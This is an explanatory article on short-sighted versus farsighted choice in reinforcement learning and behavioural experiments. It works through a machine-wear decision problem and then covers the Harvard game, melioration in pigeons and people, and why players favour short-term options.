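# Myopic and long-horizon optimisation in reinforcement-learning agents whose actions affect one another

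## Basic terms and a small decision problem worked by hand

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn what to do from reward. The agent may be a computer program, a robot, an animal or a person. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how good the immediate result was, and over many rounds comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Usually an action also affects what happens later. For example, a farmer who plants the same crop in the same field every year gets a full harvest now but wears out the soil for later years. Actions are interdependent when one action changes the rewards or options available to later ones.

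An agent can handle interdependent actions badly for different reasons. It may not look far enough ahead, it may make a sound plan but drop it halfway, or it may look ahead and keep to its plan while pursuing a reward that its designers got wrong. These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside, but they need different remedies. A longer horizon does not correct a bad reward, and an agent that commits firmly to a short-sighted plan is still short-sighted.

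### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines one by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At each step, the agent observes the state, chooses an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state.

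The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains enough information to predict the next reward and the next state, so that knowing how the agent got there adds nothing (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). For example, if a machine wears out faster after each repair, "good" and "worn" are not enough to describe its state, which must also include the number of past repairs. Using a reward also assumes that one number can represent everything the agent is supposed to care about. Abel and colleagues point out that this works only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, one of which is that the agent can rank any two outcomes.

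A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, also call it a "contingency plan", a helpful name because a policy covers situations that the agent may never reach. They allow policies that depend on the whole history, choose actions at random, or change their rule from one step to the next. If the process never ends and has finitely many states and actions, then under the usual measures of success, some policy that applies one fixed, non-random rule to the current state does as well as any of these.

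To compare policies, one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The planning horizon is how many steps ahead rewards still count. A rough measure is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still have some weight. At 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps, and the rewards after the first ten carry about 35 per cent of the total. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, use the term more strictly, for the number of stages an agent considers when it plans. A doctor who plans to run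 a test and then treat the patient has a horizon of two stages.

A low discount factor is not necessarily a mistake. Puterman and Chan show that discounting is equivalent to a risk of termination. If the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, the expected sum of an agent's undiscounted rewards is exactly the discounted return. An animal foraging where a predator may kill it at any moment is in roughly that position, and can reasonably neglect next year. Judging that an agent "does worse" therefore requires a standard from outside the agent. One option is the return at a discount factor the judge thinks is right. Another is the long-run average reward per step, which uses no discounting and ignores any gain that comes only once.

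At γ = 0 only r₀ is left. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call an agent with this discount factor "myopic" and say it becomes more farsighted as γ rises towards 1. A farsighted agent counts the later rewards of each action but still chooses one step at a time, unlike a committed agent, which adopts a policy in advance and does not reconsider it.

### Action values and the Bellman equation

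A farsighted agent needs a figure for each action that takes in what comes afterwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. When that later policy is the best one available, the action values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

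The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. E in the equation is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. For any policy other than the best, the same equation holds with that policy's own next action in place of the best one.

Q appears on both sides of the equation, so we can solve it by repeated substitution. We start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Chen and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

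### A machine that wears out

Suppose a machine is either Good or Worn, and at each step its owner uses it hard or gently. Hard use of a Good machine pays 3 and leaves it Worn. Gentle use of a Good machine pays 2 and keeps it Good. Once the machine is Worn, hard use pays 1 and keeps it Worn, while gentle use pays nothing and restores it to Good. Nothing is left to chance. With two states and two actions there are four policies of the simple kind:

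| Use when Good | Use when Worn | Rewards, starting from Good | Long-run average from Good | Return from Good, γ = 0.9 | Return from Worn, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | gentle | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| gentle | hard | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| hard | gentle | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 1.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| hard | hard | 3, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 12 | 10 |

A myopic owner compares 3 with 2 and uses the Good machine hard. The owner then compares 1 with 0 and keeps using it hard for ever. The long-run average is 1 per step, half of what gentle use earns. The myopic owner is ahead by 3 to 2 after one step, the totals are level at 4 after two, and from then on the myopic owner falls behind by 1 more at every step.

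Hard use is best in both states when the discount factor γ is below 1/2, and gentle use is best in both when γ is above 1/2. Hard use of a Good machine gains 1 now. If the owner never restores the machine, each later reward is 1 lower, and the discounted losses add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which equals 1 when γ = 1/2. If the owner restores it at the next step, the two rewards are 3 and 0 instead of 2 and 2, so the net gain is 1 − 2γ, which is zero when γ = 1/2. Restoring a Worn machine and keeping it Good gives up 1 now for an extra 1 at every later step, so the threshold is the same. At γ = 1/2, all four policies tie, with a return of 4 from Good and 2 from Worn.

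Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite problem of this sort has a threshold discount factor below 1, above which any policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the long-run average. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns of two policies can cross only finitely many times, and their ranking does not change after the last crossing. For the machine, the return of the best gentle policy minus that of permanent hard use is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at γ = 1/2.

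The threshold can be much higher, though. If hard use of a Worn machine gave a reward of 1.9 instead of 1, wear would reduce the reward by only 0.1 per step, and the owner of a Good machine would need a discount factor above about 0.91 to prefer gentle use. An owner with a factor of 0.9, which is not very myopic, would wear the machine out and get a long-run average of 1.9 when 2 was available. The smaller the lasting loss, the higher the discount factor an agent needs to avoid it, so whether an agent is farsighted enough depends on the problem.

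### Choosing step by step is not the same as being myopic

Go back to the original rewards and take γ = 0.9. The best policy is gentle use throughout, so a Good machine is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A Worn one is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, because the owner spends one unpaid step on restoring it. The Bellman equation then gives all four action values:

- Good, gentle: 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20
- Good, hard: 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2
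- Worn, gentle: 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18
- Worn, hard: 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2

An owner with this list need not plan or promise anything. At each step they look up the state and take the action with the larger number, which is always gentle use. They collect 2 per step for as long as the machine runs, the same as an owner who committed at the start to gentle use. Sutton and Barto make the general point that choosing by immediate comparison is optimal in the long run if the quantities compared are optimal values, since these already include the later consequences. They call such a choice "greedy", a word Poole and Mackworth use as a synonym for "myopic". In this example, an agent that is greedy about immediate reward ruins the machine, while one that is greedy about correct action values looks after it.

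Chen and colleagues note that a Markov decision process of this kind has at least one policy that is best from every state. An agent following that policy has no reason to depart from it when it reconsiders, whatever state it has reached, so a promise to keep to it would add nothing.

Committing to a bad policy in advance does not improve it. An owner who resolves to use the machine hard at every step, and does so, earns the 12 in the last row of the table, the same as the myopic owner. Hard use of a Good machine has a higher action value, 19.2, because that figure assumes the owner uses the machine hard once and then returns to the best policy, which restores it. The 12 is the value of hard use at every step. Each hard use loses 0.8 relative to the best policy, whether the machine is Good (20 against 19.2) or Worn (18 against 17.2). A loss of 0.8 at every step has a discounted total of 0.8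 × 10 = 8, which accounts for the whole difference between 20 and 12.

Committing to a plan can even make matters worse. Suppose the owner can only plan two steps ahead. From Good, the best two-step plan is gentle use and then hard use, which yields 2 + 3. An owner who replans after every step will use the machine gently for ever, always intending to use it hard next time, and will average 2 per step. An owner who completes each plan before making another ends the first one with a Worn machine. The best two-step plan from there is again gentle use and then hard use, which now yields 0 + 3 and leaves the machine Worn again, so this owner averages 1.5 per step in the long run.

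Looking two steps ahead is enough to find the right choice in this problem, but not to estimate the values accurately. We can solve the Bellman equation by starting with estimates of zero and updating them repeatedly. For a Good machine, the first round gives the immediate rewards, so it ranks hard use above gentle use, as a myopic agent would. The second round gives 4.7 for gentle use and 3.9 for hard use. Gentle use stays ahead in every later round, but the estimates take about fifty rounds to come within 0.1 of their true values, 20 and 19.2.

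### A policy is not a list of actions

"Sticking to a plan" can mean following a fixed policy or following a fixed sequence of actions. For the machine, the two are the same, because the best policy prescribes gentle use in both states. They can differ when chance events affect the state, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. Searching brings in more cans than waiting for someone to bring one, but each search may drain the battery. If the robot searches when the battery is low, the battery may run flat, in which case the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3.

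A robot can commit to a policy, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low", or to a fixed sequence of actions, such as "search, search, recharge". In both cases it never reconsiders, but under the policy it chooses each action by observing its battery. Under the sequence, it will sometimes start its second search on a low battery and run flat, and at other times stop to recharge a battery that is still high. An adaptive agent may therefore easily beat a fixed sequence and still have no advantage over a fixed policy.

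### When myopia costs nothing

In the simplest case, actions do not affect later rewards. Suppose the machine's condition depended only on the weather. Hard use would then give a reward of 3 instead of 2 on a Good day and 1 instead of 0 on a Worn one, so the myopic owner would always choose correctly. In the Bellman equation, the discounted term would be the same for every action, and only the immediate reward would differ between them. This assumes that the agent already knows the reward for each action. An agent that is still learning can lose by always taking the action that has looked best so far, since it may never discover the rewards of the others.

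This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A myopic agent also loses no long-term reward when its actions have later effects, provided the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the best next state. If hard use of a Good machine had given a reward of only 1.5, a myopic owner starting with a Good machine would have looked after it without considering wear.

When actions affect one another, the case for the farsighted agent rests on assumptions that the machine satisfies by construction. A commitment or a short horizon might still help in three circumstances. First, the agent's preferences may change as a reward draws near, leading it to abandon its earlier plan. Second, the rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions, as when someone predicts what it will do and responds to the prediction. Third, the agent's model or reward may contain errors, which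 can do more harm when it plans further ahead.

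## People and pigeons in the Harvard game

Unlike the machine's owner, who knew the reward for every action, people and animals usually have to learn the rewards by trying. Psychologists have tested whether they then take later rewards into account. In one such experiment, the Harvard game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. The short-term option always gives a larger reward on the current trial, but each time the player chooses it, the later rewards from both options fall. A player who always chooses the short-term option therefore ends up with less than one who never does.

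### Melioration and the matching law

The game grew out of research on pigeons. *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), by the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein, reports an experiment in which three pigeons could peck two keys. Each key followed a variable-interval schedule, in which food became available after an irregular delay and stayed available until the next peck on that key. Herrnstein changed how often each key supplied food but kept the combined average at one delivery every 1.5 minutes. The pigeons divided their pecks between the keys in nearly the same proportion as the food, deviating by about 8 per cent at most.

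This regularity is the matching law. If B is the number of responses to an option and R the number of rewards from it, then

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

In other words, a response earns the same on average whichever option it goes to.

The fit is often looser. In Herrnstein's experiment, a pigeon could get no food for 1.5 seconds after switching keys. Without that delay, two birds that got about 66 per cent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks on it. The rats in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* also preferred the richer of two levers, but divided their presses much more evenly than the law predicts.

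Herrnstein and William Vaughan later explained matching by melioration, the tendency to shift towards whichever option currently pays more. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives their rule as an equation:

dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

Here p₁ is the share of choices that go to option 1, v₁ and v₂ are the rewards each option has yielded per unit of time spent on it, and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. The shares stop changing when v₁ = v₂, which is matching, or when all choices go to one option. A meliorator compares the average rewards the options have yielded, whereas a myopic agent compares the rewards it expects from the next choice. Both ignore how a choice affects later rewards.

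Ignoring the effect of present choices on later payoffs is sometimes harmless. In the 1961 experiment, food stayed available until the pigeons collected it, and they pecked fast enough to get nearly all of it, so they lost little by matching. Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) gives an example where the loss is larger. A tennis player whose opponent has come to the net can hit either a lob over the opponent's head or a passing shot to the side. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time if it is a complete surprise and 10 per cent if the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. If the player lobs a share x of the time and the opponent comes to expect lobs at that rate, a lob wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8x and a passing shot with probability 0.3 + 0.1x.

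Almost everyone Herrnstein asked proposed using whichever shot was working better until the other overtook it. This leads to a lob share of x = 2/3, where both shots win about 37 per cent of points. The best share is about 39 per cent lobs, which wins about 44 per cent of points overall. At that share a lob wins 59 per cent of the time and a passing shot only 34 per cent, but lobbing more would lower the total because each extra lob makes the others less effective.

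The average pay at share x is x·v₁ + (1 − x)·v₂. Writing v₁′ and v₂′ for the rates at which the two pay levels change with x, its slope is

(v₁ − v₂) + [x·v₁′ + (1 − x)·v₂′]

The first part is the difference in current reward between the two options, and the part in square brackets is the indirect effect through later rewards from both. A maximiser shifts its choices until the whole sum is zero, whereas a meliorator stops when the first part is zero. Sakai and Fukai (2008) prove a general version of this in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*. They show that if the condition for the highest average reward is simplified by ignoring how rewards depend on past choices, any algorithm that meets the simplified condition ends in matching.

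Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, measure how much a person neglects the indirect effect by multiplying that effect by a weight, μ (mu). A weight of 0 gives melioration and a weight of 1 gives maximisation. For the tennis player, μ = 1/2 would lead to about 48 per cent lobs, compared with 67 per cent for a meliorator and 39 per cent for a maximiser. Unlike a discount factor, μ does not depend on how long the later effect takes to arrive, and using it requires no assumption about why the person neglects the effect.

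### Pigeons that lose food

An experimenter can tell a meliorator from a maximiser only in a task where the two behave differently. The usual task for animals pairs a variable-interval key with a variable-ratio key. The ratio key delivers food after a certain number of pecks on average. On the interval key, food becomes due as time passes, even while the pigeon is pecking the other key. A pigeon therefore gets the most food by pecking mainly at the ratio key and occasionally visiting the interval key to collect what is due. A meliorator spends much more time at the interval key, until that key's average yield has fallen to that of the ratio key.

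Prelec (1982) reviewed such experiments and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured matching. The animals seemed not to take into account how much an extra response on either key would add to their total reward. According to Herrnstein and colleagues, the rats and pigeons in a typical experiment of this kind missed between a quarter and a third of the rewards they could have had.

The pigeons' losses grew with experience in an experiment by Gene Heyman and Herrnstein, which Herrnstein describes in the 1990 article. Each of two alternatives supplied food according to its own clock. One clock ran only while the pigeon was choosing that alternative, and the other ran all the time. Two pigeons began one condition spending about a quarter of their time or less on the alternative with the continuous clock, and getting almost as much food as possible. Over several weeks of daily sessions they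 moved towards that alternative, until they were losing more than a third of their food by matching. Over the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

*Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* describes computer simulations in which choosers with various fixed preferences between the two keys all responded in proportion to the rewards. Matching on these schedules is therefore poor evidence that an animal is meliorating. The lost food is better evidence, because the amount lost depends on which key the animal prefers.

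A pigeon may also value things other than food. On an interval schedule it can rest between pecks and lose little, so time at that key has a benefit that counting food misses. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, removed most of this advantage by using two ratio schedules. Pecks on one key counted only towards that key's food, while pecks on the other counted towards the food on both. The pigeons preferred the key that counted towards both, as maximisation predicts. Herrnstein and colleagues read the result as a compromise, in which the birds used the other key more than a maximiser would but less than a meliorator would. On either reading, some of the apparent short-sightedness in the earlier experiments may have come from counting only food as reward.

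### The payoffs of the game

The version of the Harvard game in Sims, Neth and colleagues, *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), has 800 trials. On each trial the player clicks one of two buttons and wins either 2 cents or nothing. The chance of winning depends on n, the number of long-term choices among the player's last ten:

- Long-term option: (2/3)(n/10)
- Short-term option: 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10)

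| Long-term choices in the last ten | Chance of winning, long-term option | Chance of winning, short-term option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each row favours the short-term option by 1/3. But a player who always takes it stays in the top row and wins a third of the time, while one who always takes the long-term option stays in the bottom row and wins two thirds of the time. Over 800 trials at 2 cents a win, apart from a small effect of the starting history, the expected earnings are

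- always long-term: 800 × 2/3 × 2 cents = $10.67
- always short-term: 800 × 1/3 × 2 cents = $5.33

The payoffs also show how far ahead a player must look. A long-term choice lowers the chance of winning by 1/3 on the current trial. It then counts towards n for the next ten trials, and adds (2/3)(1/10) = 1/15 to the chance of winning on each of them, whichever option the player takes. The total gain is 10/15, or 2/3, twice the cost. With a discount factor γ, a long-term choice is worthwhile if

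(1/15)(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰) > 1/3

The sum in brackets has to exceed 5, which happens when γ is above about 0.87, corresponding to a planning horizon of nearly eight trials. This threshold is higher than the machine's, which was 1/2, because the benefit here arrives in ten small instalments. The threshold for the weight μ, which ignores delay, is 1/2.

The gain from a long-term choice does not depend on what the player does afterwards. As with the machine, a player who knows the payoffs and has a discount factor above the threshold therefore does not need to commit to future choices. In the last five trials, the short-term option is better because too few trials remain to make up for the long-term option's lower immediate payoff. Switching to the short-term option for those five adds one expected win, or 2 cents.

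Finding this out by experiment is harder. A player who has been taking only the short-term option wins one trial in three. If that player switches, the first long-term choice has no chance of winning. The chance then rises by 1/15 per trial, and it takes eleven trials for the player's expected total wins to match what the short-term option would have given. A player who tries the long-term option for only a few trials will therefore see it do worse.

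### How people play

Sims and colleagues had twelve students play this version. The students did not know how the rewards worked, but they were instructed to earn as much as they could and told they might win between about $5 and $11. They chose the long-term option on 46.4 per cent of trials and earned between $6.42 and $9.92, with an average of $7.72. Seven of the twelve favoured the short-term option by more than chance would explain, three favoured the long-term option, and two had no clear preference. The group's choices did not change significantly across the 800 trials, although at least two players came to choose the long-term option more often.

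These players did much worse than a maximiser and, on average, slightly worse than someone tossing a coin, who could expect to earn $8.00. They were not simply myopic either, because a myopic player who knew the payoffs would have taken the short-term option every time and earned about $5.33, well below the lowest earner. Even the player with the strongest bias mixed the two options. No single discount factor explains this mixing, because a player who knew the payoffs and had any discount factor other than the threshold would choose one option on almost every trial.

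An earlier experiment by Drazen Prelec, Vaughan and Herrnstein, which Herrnstein describes in the 1990 article, produced a stronger bias. Seventeen people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing either of two keys. Every press paid the same small sum, and the keys differed only in the wait before the next press, which was always 2 seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2. Both waits lengthened as the share of key 1 presses in the last ten rose. A player who always pressed key 2 waited 4 seconds each time, and one who always pressed key 1 waited 6. Each press of key 1 saved 2 seconds at once but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, a total of 4 seconds.

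None of the 17 people maximised their earnings. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40 per cent pressed it at least nine times in ten, although pressing it every time would have earned only 67 per cent of the maximum. A little more practice probably would not have helped, since everyone had 100 practice choices and some people continued over several sessions without any systematic change.

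Li, McClure and colleagues (2006), in *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, had people play two related games in succession, in which rewards depended on the last 20 choices. In both games, option A gave the larger immediate reward when it made up less than about a third of recent choices, and option B did when A's share was higher. Melioration therefore led people to choose A about a third of the time. In the first game that was also the best share, and the players settled near it. After 125 choices the rewards changed without warning, and the best strategy was now to choose A every time, despite a temporary drop in reward. The players tried A more often for a while, then went back to about a third, which earned them much less than choosing A every time would have.

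### Six procedures with a money machine

Herrnstein and colleagues studied what leads people to maximise. They ran six procedures with a "money machine", a screen on which one of two hoppers dropped a coin after each choice. Past choices changed the value of the coins in some procedures and the speed at which the coins fell in others. In most of the procedures, people who maximised earned about 50 per cent more than people who meliorated.

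Since the best allocation differed between procedures, the researchers converted each person's choices into an index:

1 − |best share − actual share| / |best share − melioration share|

The index is 1 at the best allocation and 0 at the allocation that melioration leads to. If the best strategy is to choose one hopper every time and a meliorator would always choose the other, an even split between them scores 0.5. The table gives averages for the last half of the paid choices, except in the procedure with hints, where the averages cover the last third and the index is calculated from the reported shares.

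| Number of people | What past choices changed | Conditions compared | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | coin value | history window of 6 or 20 choices | 0.81 or 0.67 |
| 16 | coin value | history window of 6 or 20 choices | first session: 0.53 or 0.27; second: 0.50 or 0.51 |
| 24 | coin speed | constant or shrinking gap between the options | 0.22 or 0.40 |
| 20 | coin value | constant or shrinking gap between the options | 0.69 or 0.49 |
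| 64 | coin speed | history window of 3 or 10 choices | winning coins: 0.54 or 0.15; losing coins: 0.61 or 0.26 |
| 36 | coin speed | no hint, a vague hint or an explicit hint | 0.14, 0.27 or 0.60 |

The history window is the number of recent choices that affect the current reward. A longer window moved people towards melioration in all three procedures that varied it, though in the second only during the first session. Lengthening the window spreads the same total indirect effect over more trials, so each choice makes a less visible difference. Even with a window of three choices, which covered only about 15 seconds of play, people's scores were not far above that for an even split.

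The two procedures in the middle of the table differed in whether past choices changed the coins' value or their speed. When the gap between the options stayed constant, as in the Harvard game, people who saw each coin's value as a number made the short-term choice only about 30 per cent of the time. When the constant gap was in the coins' speed, people made the short-term choice almost 80 per cent of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare numbers than to estimate and remember delays. When the gap shrank as people approached the melioration point, they made the short-term choice about half the time, whether the gap was in value or speed.

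Choosing the slower coin also takes patience, so the fifth procedure tried to separate impatience from difficulty in working out the task. In one session each coin added a cent to the person's earnings, and in another it took a cent away. People who were losing money did best by making the coins fall slowly overall. Because of the indirect effect, they could do that by repeatedly choosing the coin that was falling faster at the moment, so impatience would now help. People scored somewhat higher when losing money, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so impatience played at most a small part.

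In the last procedure, the researchers gave three groups of 12 people different instructions for the speed version with the constant gap. One group received no hint. The second read that repeated choices might affect the speed of payment from one or both dispensers. The third was told which dispenser would speed up both payments if chosen repeatedly and which would slow them down. In the final third of the session, short-term choices made up 86 per cent of choices without a hint, 73 per cent with the vague hint and 40 per cent with the explicit one.

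Only three of the 12 people with the explicit hint came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some people in the two hint groups stated a reasonable rule afterwards but had broken it on more than a quarter of their late choices. Those who had gone against the instructions gave no clear reason, said they had not fully believed them, or said the results of their choices had made them doubt the hint. In the group with the vague hint, short-term choices rose from 58 per cent in the first two thirds of the session to 73 per cent in the last third. Experience of the immediate payoffs drew this group away from the better strategy, as it had Heyman and Herrnstein's pigeons.

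Herrnstein and colleagues summarise all six procedures by saying that μ varies between 0 and 1 with the conditions. This describes how far people took the indirect effect into account, but a fixed μ does not predict individual choices when the gap is constant. Any value below 1/2 would then make a person choose the short-term option every time, and any value above 1/2 the long-term option, but many people mixed the two. The weight also does not explain why people neglected the indirect effect. Researchers disagree about whether players are impatient or cannot work out the payoffs, and Sims and colleagues argue that even an ideal learner with the same experience could come to prefer the short-term option.

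A player can do well in the Harvard game without understanding the payoffs. The fixed policy "always take the long-term option" earns almost the maximum, and anyone who is told it can follow it. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as three meals a day or a single drink before supper exist partly to serve as similar rules, limiting choices that people tend to make badly one at a time.

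Such a policy can be useful without being the best one. In Herrnstein and Prelec's model of addiction, which Herrnstein describes in the 1990 article, an addictive activity becomes less rewarding the more a person does it, and heavy use also makes the alternatives less rewarding. The best allocation includes a little of the activity. But at that level it still feels much better than anything else, so a meliorator does more and more of it and ends up far worse off. Total abstinence gives up the small benefit of moderate use but still leaves the person better off than melioration does.

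## Why players of the Harvard game favour the short-term option

The popularity of the short-term option has two main explanations. The first is that players are impatient and give too little weight to wins that come several trials later. The second is that players would gladly wait for the larger total but cannot tell how their choices affect later rewards.

Both explanations predict that most players will do badly at first, but they differ on what would help. An impatient player should keep taking the short-term option even after learning how the rewards work, and should do even worse if the benefit of a long-term choice takes longer to arrive. A player who lacks knowledge should improve with practice, clearer signals or simpler payoffs.

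Impatience for money is unlikely to be why players favour the short-term option. In Sims and colleagues' experiment, students made 800 choices in about 45 minutes, or one every 3.4 seconds. A player who knew the payoffs would prefer the short-term option only if their discount factor were below about 0.87 per trial. At that rate, a reward a minute away is worth less than a tenth of an immediate one. The students also received all their money at the end of the session, so choosing the short-term option did not get them paid sooner. At most, they could have been impatient to see a win on the screen.

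### Players who cannot tell the states apart

The chance of winning depends on n, the number of long-term choices among the last ten, but the screen looks the same whatever n is. This is an example of "perceptual aliasing", in which different states look alike. Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, compare the player to a hotel guest trying to find a room when every floor has the same decoration.

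Aliasing does particular harm to a learner that estimates action values. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps an estimate for each action in each state and corrects it after every reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The square brackets contain the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

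Suppose a learner treats every trial as the same state and chooses at random. On average n is 5, so the short-term option wins two thirds of the time and the long-term option one third. Because the learner sees only one state, the discounted value of the next state adds the same amount to its estimates for both options. The estimates settle 1/3 apart in favour of the short-term option, whatever the discount factor, so a farsighted learner that cannot tell the states apart ranks the options as a myopic one does.

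After ten long-term choices in a row, a short-term choice is certain to win. The earlier choices raised its chance of winning from 1/3 to 1, but a learner that cannot see n credits the whole win to the short-term option. A learner that could see n would learn that states with a high n are worth more and that long-term choices lead to them.

In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) tested whether people do better when they can see the state. Their players chose between two robots producing oxygen on Mars, and some had a row of ten lights that indicated the current state. Players whose lights matched the state chose better than players without lights. Cues helped more when they made it easy to apply experience from one state to another. Gureckis and Love explain the benefit with a model based on Q-learning, in which the lights give the learner distinct states to attach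 values to.

Zaval and Gureckis varied how well the lights distinguished the ten states of their game. In their experiment, 180 students played 500 trials with no lights, two, five or ten. With ten lights, each state had its own. With five, the active light went round a circle twice as the number of long-term choices rose, so each light stood for both a poor state and a better one. Players with ten lights made more long-term choices than those with two or five, but their lead over players with no lights just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ambiguous lights may therefore have reduced long-term choices compared with having no lights. In a second experiment, the five lights went round only once for some players, so each light stood for two neighbouring states, but these players did no better overall.

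### What an ideal learner would conclude

Sims and colleagues asked what their students could reasonably have believed about the game. They built a Bayesian learner, a program that gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the results. The learner has to work out three things:

1. **The history window.** This is the number of past choices that affect the current chance of winning. The learner starts by treating every length from 0 to 10 as equally likely.
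2. **The grouping of histories into states.** A window of ten allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices, but only 11 states matter, one for each value of n. The learner does not know this. For all it knows, five long-term choices followed by five short-term ones might pay differently from ten alternating choices.
3. **The reward probabilities.** For each state, the learner must estimate the chance of winning with each button. At first it treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

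If the learner treated every sequence as a separate state, it would learn almost nothing, because it would rarely meet the same sequence twice. Its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, therefore favours putting a new sequence into an existing state but always leaves some chance of creating a new state. For each hypothesis about the window and grouping, the learner counts the wins and losses for each button in each state. If the chance of winning is θ, a particular series with k wins and m losses has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵐ. The learner multiplies these probabilities for all buttons and states to measure how well the hypothesis fits the data, then multiplies the result by the prior to get the hypothesis's new relative weight.

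Sims and colleagues fed each student's actual choices and results into the learner. For about the first 200 trials, it gave the highest probability to a window of 0, meaning that past choices made no difference. If that were true, the better button would be the one that had won more often, which is usually the short-term one. Even after 800 trials, the learner still gave some probability to windows other than 10.

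After 400 trials, the learner predicted the rewards from eleven strategies, ranging from always short-term to always long-term. For about half the students, it ranked always short-term highest and always long-term lowest. When a student's experience led the learner to rate the long-term option more highly, the student also tended to choose it more over the next 100 trials, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the experiment. However, a student who already favoured the long-term option would both see more of its benefits and tend to keep choosing it, which weakens the correlation as evidence.

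The students' choices determined what they saw, so they may have reasoned well from poor evidence that better exploration would have improved. Sims and colleagues partly addressed this objection by letting the learner choose for itself, and it too came to favour the short-term option. Even when it chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials, or nearly 24 hours of play, to find that the long-term option was better. Choosing the long-term option 75 per cent of the time did not help, because the occasional short-term choices then nearly always won.

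When the simulated player repeated its previous choice three quarters of the time, however, the learner could estimate the rewards accurately in roughly the 800 trials that the students had. Runs of the same choice move n closer to 0 and 10, where the effect of past choices is easiest to see, while independent random choices keep it between 3 and 7 on about 89 per cent of trials.

A deliberate test would be faster still. Suppose a player tries each button for 50 trials in a row and ignores the first ten trials of each run, while n is still changing. The player can expect about 27 wins in the remaining 40 trials with the long-term option and 13 with the short-term one, a difference of about three standard errors. A player who thought to test the buttons this way could therefore have found the difference within 100 trials. Sims and colleagues reply that nothing in the game suggests that runs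 would be informative. But the students knew that their winnings depended on their choices, and anyone who suspected a cumulative effect had a reason to try each button for a while. Sims and colleagues make a good case that many students chose sensibly given what they had seen, but a weaker one that they explored sensibly.

The result also depends on the learner's prior, which does not favour the true rule that only the number of long-term choices matters. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a prior closer to the truth would speed up learning, and that people may have one, since they tend to expect increasing linear relationships like those in the game. When the researchers built the true rule into the learner, it learned faster but still needed several thousand trials to estimate the rewards accurately.

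People may also have good reason to doubt at first that past choices matter. In simulations reported in *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024), decision-makers who divided their effort among several options by repeated matching, a form of melioration, got about 92 per cent of the maximum reward. Someone used to such problems would lose little by ignoring indirect effects and might not look for them in the laboratory.

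### Practice with simpler payoffs

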